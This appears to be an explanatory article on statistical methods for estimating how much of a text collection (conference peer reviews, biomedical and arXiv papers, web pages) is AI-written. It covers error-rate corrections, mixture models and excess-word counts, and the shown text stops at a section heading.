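# Estimating how much text is written with AI without judging individual authors

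## Why estimate a share when single texts cannot be judged

Large language models are programs that write fluent prose on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people have used them to draft or polish peer reviews, scientific papers, admissions essays, web pages and social media posts, often without saying so. For any one text, it is frequently impossible to tell whether the author used a model. The fraction of a large collection that people wrote with AI is easier to estimate, because this does not require judging any single text. This fraction is the share, which statisticians also call the prevalence. Researchers calculate it over sentences, documents, pages or accounts, and the choice of this unit of counting can change the result a good deal.

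The distinction between judging single items and measuring a whole collection predates chatbots. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a book-length survey of the statistics involved, illustrates it with two questionnaires. A phone company that surveys customer satisfaction so it can call the customers who may leave needs to classify each customer correctly. A market researcher who asks people about onions in cheeseburgers only needs to know how many like them. Similarly, an editor who suspects a reviewer of using AI needs a correct judgment about that reviewer's text, while a conference that wants to know whether its reviewing has changed only needs to estimate the share of AI-written text, which it can do with much weaker evidence about each review.

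Wrong verdicts on single texts also do damage that a small error in an estimated share does not. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review when a journalist reported that a commercial program had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the matter was unresolved when *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described it.

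### Two error rates and a base rate

A detector is a program that scores or labels a single text as AI-written or human-written. Its sensitivity is the fraction of AI texts that it correctly labels as AI, and its false positive rate is the fraction of human texts that it wrongly labels as AI. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.) An editor holding a flagged review wants to know how likely it is to be AI-written. That probability depends on both rates and also on how common AI-written reviews are.

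Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, 10% of them AI-written, and runs a detector that catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It flags 900 AI reviews and 180 human ones, so one flag in six is wrong. If only 1% of the reviews are AI-written, it flags 90 AI reviews and 198 human ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a mathematical account of AI-text detection, gives a similar example, with a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are right about 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% of the time when half of them are.

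The 2% rate is only an illustration. Detectors' actual false positive rates range from far below it to far above it, depending on the program, the kind of text and what counts as a flag. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram sort texts into "AI", "mixed" and "human", and GPTZero adds a level of confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests both on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. When only the "AI" label counted as a flag, both had very low false positive rates. Also counting "mixed" and less confident labels raised the rate per essay about tenfold. The rate per applicant is higher still, because applicants submit several essays and any of them can be flagged. With a 2% rate and four essays, an honest applicant would have roughly an 8% chance of at least one flag, if the errors were independent.

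### From flags to a share

The obvious way to estimate a share is to run the detector on every text and use the percentage it flags, the raw flagged share. Researchers in Esuli and colleagues' field call this method "classify and count". For the imaginary conference, the raw flagged share is 10.8% when the true share is 10%, which may be close enough. When the true share is 1%, the raw flagged share is 2.88%, nearly three times as high.

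Simple algebra repairs this, provided that the two error rates are known. Write *p* for the true share, *r* for the raw flagged share, *S* for the sensitivity and *F* for the false positive rate. AI texts make up a fraction *p* of the collection and the detector flags a fraction *S* of them. Human texts make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and it flags a fraction *F* of those. So

*r* = *S* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*) = *F* + (*S* − *F*) × *p*

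and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

or, in words, share = (raw flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate). For the first conference this is (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 8.8 / 88, or 10%. For the second it is (2.88 − 2) / 88 = 0.88 / 88, or 1%. Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as the remedy for counting positive tests. Esuli and colleagues trace it back further, to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. What it yields is the corrected share.

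The numerator subtracts the flags that fall on human texts, and the denominator scales the result up to account for the AI texts that the detector missed. Neither correction requires knowing which flags were wrong, so the share can be well established even though each individual flag is doubtful.

The formula cannot be used if a detector flags human and AI texts equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information about the share. If the flagged share is below the supposed false positive rate, the corrected share is negative. Researchers often replace negative values with zero, which Esuli and colleagues consider hard to justify. In a set of collections with no AI text, chance will push some estimates slightly above zero and others slightly below. Replacing the negative estimates with zero before averaging makes the average positive, even though the collections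 contain no AI text.

Plain counting, meanwhile, can look perfectly sound in testing. It gives the right answer whenever the false positives happen to equal the missed AI texts in number, and for the detector above that happens at a share of one sixth. A developer who tried it on a test collection with that composition would find no error. The trouble appears on a collection with a different share:

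| True share | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Raw flagged share | Corrected share | Corrected share if the false positive rate is really 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 10.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 50.6% |

(Counts are per 10,000 texts, at a false positive rate of 2%. The last column keeps 2% in the formula while the detector wrongly flags 3%.)

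Counting overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. Esuli and colleagues show this in an experiment with 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They trained nine classifiers on samples in which 10% to 90% of the reviews were positive, then had each one count positives in test samples whose true proportion ran from 0% to 100%. The estimates always fell between the true proportion and the proportion in the training sample, and were very often closer to the training proportion. A classifier learns both what each kind of text looks like and how common it was in training, and both affect how it labels new texts. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) also finds, by calculation, that plain counting is unreliable when the share differs moderately or greatly from the share in training.

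Statisticians call it prior probability shift when the share of AI texts changes but the AI texts and the human texts each look the same as before. This is a reasonable first description of AI writing, because who or what wrote a text determines its style and not the reverse. If this is the only change, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right share in a large enough sample. But other things may be changing too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that most experiments on methods for estimating shares have covered prior probability shift and neglected other kinds of shift. A method's good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a collection where writing habits have also changed.

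### What a wrong error rate does

The last column of the table is the main reason for caution. Suppose the true share is 1% and the detector wrongly flags 3% of human reviews, but the analyst believes it wrongly flags 2%. Out of 10,000 reviews, the detector flags 90 AI reviews and 297 human ones, a raw flagged share of 3.87%. The correction then gives 1.87 / 88, or about 2.1%, more than double the true share. If the detector had wrongly flagged only 1% of human reviews, the same correction would have given an estimate slightly below zero.

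At a share of 10%, the same mistake gives an estimate of 11%, which most readers would accept. An error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by a nearly fixed amount (in this example, about one percentage point for each point of error), so it matters little when the share is large but can exceed the share itself when it is small. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate by the same proportion at every share, so it does not make rare AI use look common. If the detector catches 80% of AI texts instead of the assumed 90%, the formula gives 8.9% when the true share is 10% and 0.89% when it is 1%.

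Collecting more texts does not fix either of these errors. It reduces only the chance error, which depends on which texts ended up in the sample and which of them the detector happened to flag. If 1% of reviews are written with AI, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the corrected share is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 reviews and about 0.02 with a million. But if the false positive rate is really 3%, higher than the correction assumes, it adds 1.1 percentage points in both cases, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. A very large study can therefore report a very narrow interval around the wrong share.

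Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with blood tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (a raw share of 5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The paper takes the test's error rates from a separate study that included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected share is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. By the paper's variance formula, about four fifths of that uncertainty comes from those 32 people.

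A survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, shows how much an estimate can depend on such details. Its researchers found 50 positives among 3,330 people. They reweighted the sample to match the county's population, which turned the 50 positives into the equivalent of 94, and corrected for test errors. They reported a share of 2.75%, with an interval from 2.01% to 3.49%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyses the survey, carries the uncertainty about the test's error rates through the whole calculation, and estimates 1.89%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that even 0% is compatible with the data if the false positive rate was high enough, though it notes that common sense rules this out. It also finds that the estimated share rises by about 1.3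 percentage points for each point the false positive rate is lowered.

Text detectors face a further difficulty because human texts differ from one another far more than blood samples do. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an openly available detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in an English benchmark, a standard test collection. They then ran it on real web pages from 2019 to 2021, when there was almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of pages in English only, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A correction that assumed a 1% false positive rate and a sensitivity of 72%, roughly what this detector achieved on one benchmark of English AI text, would have put the AI share of those bilingual pages at about 39%. The wrong flags also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Such errors are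 not independent, so they do not average out the way coin tosses do.

The usual remedy is to measure the false positive rate on a pre-ChatGPT baseline, which consists of texts of the same kind from before ChatGPT's release. Researchers treat all of these texts as human-written, so every flag counts as a mistake. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, did this for computer science papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post their work. On papers from 2020 to 2022, one of their two methods reported AI text in 13.1% of review papers (papers that survey earlier research) and 1.9% of the others. They corrected each group by its own rate. A single correction for both would have left a gap of about 11 percentage points that had nothing to do with AI.

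### Three families of method

Nearly all serious estimates of AI writing use one of three kinds of method, which are more similar than they look: detectors with corrected errors, mixture models, and counts of excess words.

A corrected-detector study runs an existing detector and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula or some elaboration of it. Visokay and colleagues do this for five million web pages, using two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. Elazar and Antoniak use a simpler version, which assumes that their method misses no AI text and so sets the sensitivity to 100%. If that assumption is false, the estimate is somewhat too low. For the imaginary conference, it would be 9% instead of 10%.

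A mixture model does not need labels on individual texts. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) treat a collection of peer reviews as a mix of two sources, human and AI, each with its own pattern of word use, and look for the proportions that make the observed words most probable. They learn these patterns from reference texts of known origin, using reviews from before ChatGPT for the human source and reviews they had a model write for the AI source.

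Excess-word counts rely on marker words, which language models use much more often than human writers do. The analyst projects how often a word would have appeared if nobody used language models (its no-AI rate) and compares that with its actual rate. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives the example of the ordinary word "these". In December 2025 it occurred in 50% of the abstracts in a large biomedical archive, against a projected 33%. The excess of 17 points is a lower bound on the share of abstracts written or edited with AI. Only the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word could have gained it, which gives a tighter lower bound of 17 / 67, or 25%.

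That second calculation is the Rogan–Gladen correction again. It uses the presence of the word "these" as the detector, with a false positive rate of 33%. The sensitivity is unknown, so the calculation sets it to the maximum, 100%. A mixture model reduced to a single word gives the same equation, but with a sensitivity estimated from the AI reference texts. The word "these" is quite usable as one ingredient of an estimate over many thousands of abstracts, although it would be an absurd detector for single abstracts because it would flag a third of all human authors.

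The families also share weak points, since all of them need texts of known origin. Texts written before November 2022 can serve as the human examples, at least for kinds of writing that existed then. Researchers have to generate the AI examples, guessing which models people use and what they ask for. Liang and colleagues sensibly advise choosing the model closest to the one writers were likely using at the time, but this gets harder as the number of models grows. In 2026, Visokay and colleagues had to measure sensitivity for languages other than English using AI texts from 2023 models.

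All of these methods also assume that writing habits stay the same apart from the use of AI. Topics and writers both change, and Liang and colleagues name these as sources of error, along with possible changes in the proportion of non-native speakers. People may also pick up words that a model uses often from reading its prose. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes its lower bound as valid only under stated assumptions. It also tests the method on abstracts from 2022, where almost any excess must be a false positive caused by changing topics, journal formatting or the software that splits Korean text into words. This check shows how much habits had changed by 2022, but analysts have to model how much human writing would have changed by 2026 without AI, because no archive contains that writing.

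Text counts as "AI-assisted" whether a researcher has a model correct the grammar of a finished paragraph, has it turn five bullet points into a full review, or pastes in a paper and submits the output unchanged. Elazar and Antoniak caution that current detection methods cannot tell such uses apart, so the share of text that is AI-assisted does not by itself show how much is careless or dishonest.

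## Peer reviews at AI conferences, 2023–2024: a mixture of human and AI word use

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and several of these post their peer reviews on a public website, OpenReview. A mixture model needs many texts of one kind from both before and after ChatGPT, and these reviews provide them. Liang and colleagues took nearly 50,000 reviews from four conferences that did their reviewing in 2023. ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023 cover machine learning in general, CoRL 2023 covers robot learning, and EMNLP 2023 covers language processing.

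### From word rates to a share

The human reference texts are about 40,000 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022. For the AI reference texts, the researchers gave GPT-4 the text of a paper and the headings of the review form, and asked for a review. They chose the June 2023 version of the model because reviewers could have used it at the time.

They then split the reviews into sentences and kept only the adjectives. They also dropped technical terms, which they identified from the keywords that authors supply with their papers. For each remaining adjective *t*, they computed *p*(*t*), the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and *q*(*t*), the fraction of AI sentences that do.

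Most sentences occur only once, so nobody can count how often people write a given sentence. The method instead builds a sentence's probability from the word rates, as if each adjective appeared or stayed away independently of the others. For a human writer, the probability of the adjectives in a sentence *x* is

*P*(*x*) = [product of *p*(*t*) over the adjectives in *x*] × [product of 1 − *p*(*t*) over the adjectives not in *x*]

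and *Q*(*x*), the probability for an AI writer, has the same form with *q*(*t*). If a fraction α of the sentences in the collection come from AI, the probability of meeting *x* there is

(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*).

Here α is the share. Each candidate value of α makes the observed sentences more or less probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all *n* sentences gives the likelihood of the whole collection, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

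*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*xᵢ*) + α*Q*(*xᵢ*)].

The estimate is the α at which this sum is largest.

With a single word the calculation fits on one line. Suppose an adjective occurs in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and 200 of 10,000 new sentences (2%) contain it. The log-likelihood is

*L*(α) = 200 log(0.01 + 0.10α) + 9,800 log(0.99 − 0.10α),

which peaks where the predicted rate, 0.01 + 0.10α, equals the observed 0.02. So α = 10%. At that share, a sentence containing the word still has only a 55% chance of being AI-written, because 90 of the 200 come from human reviewers.

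The adjective "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to occur in a sentence of an ICLR 2024 review as in a sentence of an earlier ICLR review, and "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely.

For the uncertainty, Liang and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw a new collection of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and estimate α again. They do this 30,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They also prove a bound on the error. If *P* and *Q* are exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate lies within

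√(2 log(2/δ) / *n*) / (κα(1 − α))

of the true share, where κ measures how clearly the two sources differ. Four times as many sentences halve this bound. But *P* and *Q* are never exactly right, and neither the bound nor the bootstrap covers the mistakes in them.

### Blends of known proportion

To measure those mistakes, the researchers mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI reviews, varying the AI share from 0% to 25%, and ran the estimator on each mixture. Its estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points on ICLR 2023 reviews and by at most 2.4 points on NeurIPS and CoRL reviews, which were not used to learn the word rates.

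The estimator overstates low shares of AI text and understates high ones, as does simply counting the texts a detector flags. On the ICLR blends, the estimate was 1.6% when the true share was zero, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%.

The assumption that words occur independently can by itself produce errors like those in the validation. If two adjectives always appeared together, in human and AI sentences alike, each at the rates in the example above, the product formula would count the pair as two separate pieces of evidence. The estimate would then be 4.4% for a collection with no AI text, 9.6% when the true share is 10%, and 17.4% when it is 25%. Real adjectives are much less tightly linked, and a slow drift in reviewers' vocabulary could also contribute to the validation errors.

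Liang and colleagues also compared their method with detectors that label one sentence at a time. One ready-made detector labelled about 99% of sentences as AI whatever the blend, and another labelled well under 1%. A third detector's estimate rose only from 11.3% to 12.1% as the true AI share in the ICLR reviews rose from 0% to 25%. The best alternative was a classifier that the team built by training BERT, an older language model, on the same reference texts. Its largest error was 6.2 percentage points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 on the other venues, compared with 1.8 and 2.4 for the mixture method. The mixture method also needs far less computation, at about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence compared with 2.7 billion.

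The accuracy comparison somewhat favors the mixture method because the team used the classifier's raw flagged share, without correcting for its error rates. On the ICLR blends, that share rises almost linearly from 1.1% to 18.8%, which implies a false positive rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of about 72%. Correcting for those rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula brings every ICLR estimate within 0.3 points of the truth, although the rates came from the same blends. The mixture method's real advantage is that it transfers better between conferences. On the NeurIPS blend with a true AI share of 25%, it estimates 24.1%, while the classifier corrected with the ICLR rates gives about 18% because it catches far fewer AI sentences there.

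Two further tests show what kinds of AI use the estimator counts. When ChatGPT only corrected the grammar of human reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose slightly, from 1.5% to 2.2%. When the model expanded bullet-point summaries of human reviews into full reviews, the estimator counted most of the resulting text as AI. Mixing 10% of this text with human reviews gave an estimate of 10.6% for ICLR, although a 25% mix gave only 20.6% for NeurIPS. The estimator therefore does little to distinguish a reviewer who reads the paper, notes five objections and has ChatGPT write them up from one who has ChatGPT write the review without opening the paper. Liang and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence that AI wrote reviews from scratch.

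### What the 2023 reviews showed

| Conference | Reviews | Last estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate for reviews from 2023 | Adjusted using the blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 27,992 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| NeurIPS | 14,389 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CoRL | 759 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| EMNLP | 6,419 | no data | 16.9% | no data |

(The last column is the true share at which the blends from the same conference gave such an estimate, interpolated between neighbouring blends.)

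The rise is far larger than the validation error at ICLR and NeurIPS, and smaller but still clear at CoRL. EMNLP's estimate is the highest, but it is also the least well validated because no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT were available. Liang and colleagues suggest that it is the highest because language specialists encountered the new tools earlier.

Using word rates learned from the reviews of 15 Nature portfolio journals, the paper estimated the share of AI text in those journals' reviews at 1.0% (interval 0.7% to 1.3%) shortly before ChatGPT's release and 1.6% (1.4% to 1.8%) after it. The paper treats this as no significant increase. The intervals don't quite overlap, but ordinary drift in vocabulary could easily produce a gap that small.

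All these figures are shares of sentences. The average review has about 26 sentences, so 10.6% is fewer than three per review. The estimate would be about the same if one reviewer in ten had submitted only AI text or if every reviewer had let ChatGPT write two or three sentences. The paper's appendix includes a version that uses whole reviews as the unit, with a result of 16.3% for ICLR 2024. But its results are identical, to the decimal, to those of a different experiment, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the AI reference texts, and they match only that experiment's validation. One table is evidently a copy of the other, so the 16.3% should not be quoted as a share of reviews.

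Because the method works on any large enough group of sentences, the researchers could split the reviews and compare the parts:

- ICLR reviews that arrived in the last three days before the deadline had an estimated share of 11.3%, against 8.8% for earlier ones.
- ICLR reviewers who never replied in the discussion with authors had 13.3%, and those who replied four or more times had 3.6%. At NeurIPS the gap was wider still, 12.8% against 1.9%.
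- Reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or lower out of 5 had 13.2% at ICLR, against 10.7% for the rest. At CoRL and EMNLP this difference is within the margin of error.
- Reviews containing "et al.", a sign of a scholarly citation, had 6.5% at ICLR, and those without it 12.8%.

To measure how similar reviews of the same paper were, the team converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the embeddings for each paper. At ICLR, the estimated share of AI text was 13.1% in the reviews closest to their paper's average and 7.2% in those farthest from it.

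The data cannot establish that ChatGPT caused these patterns by making reviewers disengage and all say the same thing. A reviewer who is short of time may start late, skip the discussion and use ChatGPT for that reason. Someone reviewing outside their field may ask ChatGPT for help because they already feel unsure. And, as Liang and colleagues point out, a reviewer who cites little might have cited little without ChatGPT.

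The method detects AI text only by its adjectives. A generic human review, full of general praise, may use the same adjectives and also resemble the average review. Running the same comparisons on reviews from before ChatGPT would show how much of each gap is a false signal, but the published comparisons cover only later reviews. A false signal seems unlikely to explain all of the large reply effect, but it might explain the small confidence effect.

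### How much depends on the reference texts

The bootstrap interval for EMNLP is half a percentage point either way. Other reasonable choices of words or of AI model move the estimate much further:

| Basis of the estimate | ICLR 2023 (before ChatGPT) | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 1.3% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives (main result) | 1.6% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Verbs | 2.4% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
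| Nouns | 2.4% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5 reviews as AI texts | 3.6% | 16.3% | 24.0% |

Every row shows a steep rise, so the finding that AI text had entered the reviews holds for every part of speech, but the estimated share varies, especially at EMNLP. Liang and colleagues preferred adjectives because they performed best on the blends. Nouns are less reliable because their use changes with research topics. The noun-based estimate for NeurIPS had already risen from 2.1% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

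The last row matters because the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5 in 2023, and nobody knows which version reviewers used. Based on the blends, an estimate of 16.3% with GPT-3.5 reference texts corresponds to a true share of about 12% if the reviewers used GPT-4, and about 15% if they used GPT-3.5. A range of 10% to 15% of sentences is therefore a fairer summary for ICLR 2024 than 10.6% plus or minus 0.2.

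The prompt also affects how accurate the estimates are. When Liang and colleagues tested their word rates on AI reviews written to a different, much more detailed prompt, the largest error grew only from 2.4 to 3.9 percentage points. But both prompts asked for a complete review, so the test did not cover requests to polish an existing text, which change far fewer words.

Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, made their reference texts by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 10,000 abstracts from 2022 with the instruction "revise the following sentences". They then measured how much the frequency of each word changed. If revision changes a word's frequency by a proportion *r*, and a fraction η of abstracts have been revised this way, the word's average frequency should change by η × *r*. They fitted η to the observed changes in many words by least squares and got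 about 35% for computer science abstracts in early 2024.

For the same kind of abstracts from the same months, Liang's group had estimated 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* cites this pair of results as evidence that such estimates depend strongly on prompts and models. The one-word example shows how. If AI text contains the word in 11% of sentences, an observed rate of 2% implies a share of 10%. If people mostly ask for light revision, and revised text contains it in only 6%, the same 2% implies 20%. Weaker fingerprints require more users to explain the same change. (The units differ as well. Liang's group counts sentences and Geng and Trotta count abstracts, and an abstract can be partly AI-written.)

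Neither number is simply wrong. Geng and Trotta call theirs "LLM impact" and avoid the word "proportion", because different uses of LLMs affect word frequencies differently. Their data suggest that one gentle prompt does not represent real use very well. When GPT-3.5 revised computer science abstracts, the frequency of "is" fell by 14% and that of "are" by 17%. The drops were smaller in most other fields. Yet across arXiv the frequency of the two words fell by more than 10% in 2023. For this kind of revision to be the only cause, well over a third of authors would have had to use it. Either some authors used ChatGPT more heavily, or something else changed as well.

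The remaining assumption is that human reviewers' habits stay fixed. This is reasonable for the 2023 reviews, because the adjective-based estimate for NeurIPS stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% from 2019 to 2022, and a sudden change of vocabulary the next year would be a strange coincidence. The assumption gets harder to defend each year. It can also fail immediately on a different kind of text. This method produced the 13.1% false signal that Elazar and Antoniak found on old review papers.

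### Papers, complaints and press releases

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) applied the method to a collection of 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, sampling up to 2,000 a month from each field. It changed the method by using the full vocabulary and by producing the AI texts in two steps. A model first summarised a human paragraph as an outline, then wrote a new paragraph from the outline. This keeps the content nearly the same, so differences in word rates reflect style more than subject.

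By September 2024, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences in abstracts was 22.5% in computer science, 8.9% in the Nature portfolio and 7.7% in mathematics. For November 2022, when the true share was practically zero, the method estimated 2.4% to 3.4% in these fields. On blends its error stayed below 3.5 points, but it again overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones, a bias the researchers list among its limitations. They consider the trends more reliable than the levels, which is the right way to read a figure like 7.7%. Of 200 computer science papers from February 2024 that the team read by hand, only two disclosed using a language model.

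This study also went a little further in separating cause from effect. Abstracts that closely resemble another abstract had a higher estimated share of text written with AI (23.0% against 18.7%). AI may make papers more alike, or crowded fields may lead people to use AI. To help distinguish the two, the researchers compared papers with high and low estimated AI use to older work. The two groups were about equally distant from their nearest neighbours among 2022 papers, which suggests that their topics were equally crowded, but their distances to 2023 papers differed more. This favours the explanation that AI makes papers more alike, but doesn't settle the question.

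Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then applied the method outside science in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 17.7% of the text of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by August 2024. The estimates were 23.8% for corporate press releases on one distribution service, Newswire, in September 2024, and 13.7% for United Nations press releases. For LinkedIn job postings, the estimate was 3% to 4% overall, but up to 10% for small firms and 10% to 15% for some roles at small firms founded since 2015.

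Growth nearly stopped in most of these collections. The estimate for complaints had reached 15.3% by August 2023, and the estimate for Newswire peaked at 24.3% that December. Liang and colleagues suggest that either the people inclined to use AI had already started, or text from newer models had become harder to distinguish from human writing. The second explanation would mean that AI use kept growing while the method became worse at detecting it. However, estimates for scientific papers kept rising through the same months of 2024, so the method could still detect AI use in some kinds of writing. But scientists and press officers may use different models in different ways, and the levelling off is weak evidence that adoption stopped.

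Weixin Liang, the first author of all three studies, brings them together in his Stanford thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026). The thesis first presents an earlier experiment, in which seven widely used detectors wrongly labelled as AI more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers taking a language test. That result helps to explain why he wanted a method that didn't involve judging individual authors.

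### The rise reaches Nature Communications

The earlier study found no clear rise at the Nature journals, but *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) later found one at *Nature Communications*, one of the 15 journals in that study. Instead of the mixture method, Shen and Wang used a detector that classifies whole reviews. They trained it on human reviews from 2021 and on reviews generated by DeepSeek Reasoner, then applied it unchanged to later years. At *Nature Communications*, it flagged none of 348 reviews from 2022, 0.35% in 2023, 1.74% in 2024 and 12.32% in 2025, with the steepest quarterly rise at the end of 2024. At ICLR, the flagged share rose from zero in 2023 to 7.32% in 2024 and 19.99% in 2025, close to the 21% that the detection company Pangram reported for the following year's conference.

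These are raw flagged shares, but correcting for false positives would change little, because the detector flagged almost nothing before ChatGPT. Its sensitivity is more uncertain. All its AI examples came from one model and one prompt, so the detector may have missed reviewers who used ChatGPT or edited the output. Shen and Wang therefore think their figures understate AI-assisted reviewing. The sample is also small. The 12.32% is 50 of 406 reviews, so the chance error is about three percentage points either way.

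Even so, the jump from 2024 to 2025 is much too large to be chance. It also fits the earlier result, because Liang's group had reviews only of papers accepted up to 2023, and this detector found one suspicious review in 287 for that year. Journal reviewers seem to have started using AI a year or two after conference reviewers.

### Using the estimate on single reviews

The mixture likelihood can be computed for 26 sentences as well as for 700,000, and some researchers have used it to detect AI use in individual texts. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) first filters reviews with a list of terms and then applies the estimator to each remaining text, citing its average error of less than 5%, but that figure applies to large collections. By the square-root rule, the conference intervals imply that an adjective-based estimate from one average review has a standard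 error of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, did the same on a larger scale to ask whether reviewers who use AI favour papers written with AI. They collected over 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They counted a text as AI-assisted if its estimated α was above 15%. At ICLR 2025, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers were above this cut-off, which is so low that many of these labels must be wrong. Moreover, the word rates came from abstracts of computer science papers, which do not read like reviews.

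Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak work in general and do not favour AI writing. On ICLR's ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews rated human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This 0.38-point difference remained after correcting for research area. But AI-assisted papers were also weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every sort. When the researchers compared only reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to about 0.1 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Among accepted papers, there was no clear sign of a difference.

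That is probably right for most of the effect, but the evidence that there is no favouritism at all is weaker. Once the papers are sorted by quality, each group contains between 29 and 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest preference. One analysis still found extra leniency of about half a point for papers of middling quality.

The labelling may account for some of the apparent leniency of AI reviews. Adjectives typical of AI reviews include "commendable", "innovative" and "excellent", so a human reviewer's text may be more likely to be labelled as AI if the reviewer likes the paper. If the word rates from abstracts also associate praise with AI, some of the difference in ratings comes from the labelling.

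An experiment that does not require labeled reviews also supports the finding. The team had GPT-4o review well over a thousand papers from the 2025 conferences. For ICLR papers, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality, so it was far more lenient toward weak papers than human reviewers were. Reviewers who use AI evidently do not just copy its score, because their ratings still track quality to some extent.

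The distinction between leniency and favouritism matters for how conferences assign reviewers. For its 2026 conference, ICML asked authors and reviewers whether they accept a strict or a permissive policy on AI use, and matched them by their answers. Sharma and colleagues object that this sends AI-assisted papers, which are weaker on average, to the reviewers most likely to let weak papers through.

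## Biomedical papers, 2022–2025: counting words that appear too often

The estimates for peer reviews depended on guesses about which model reviewers used and what they asked it to do. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided those guesses by using a method from epidemiology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, statisticians compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years, without needing to know what any one person died of. Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared with the frequency expected from earlier years, using 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

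### The 379 words

For each word, the team computed the fraction of each year's abstracts that contain it. They then projected the 2024 fraction from those for 2021 and 2022. A word that rose from 4.0% to 4.2% between those years would reach 4.6% by 2024 at the same pace. If a word had become rarer, they used its 2022 fraction as the projection, which makes any later excess look smaller.

Some words far exceeded their projected frequency in relative terms, and others in absolute terms. "Delves" occurred in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, but it is still a rare word. "Potential" is common, and its frequency was 5.2 percentage points above the projection.

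Events also change vocabulary. In 2017 the word "zika" was 40 times as frequent as its earlier trend implied. The researchers therefore took all 900 words that had shown an excess in any year since 2013 and sorted them into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each came from. Almost all the excess words of the pandemic years were content words, while almost all those of 2024 were style words. There were 379 style words in 2024, and two thirds of them were verbs. No new disease or research topic explains a sudden rise in words like "underscore" across thousands of unrelated papers.

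### Why the gap is only a lower bound

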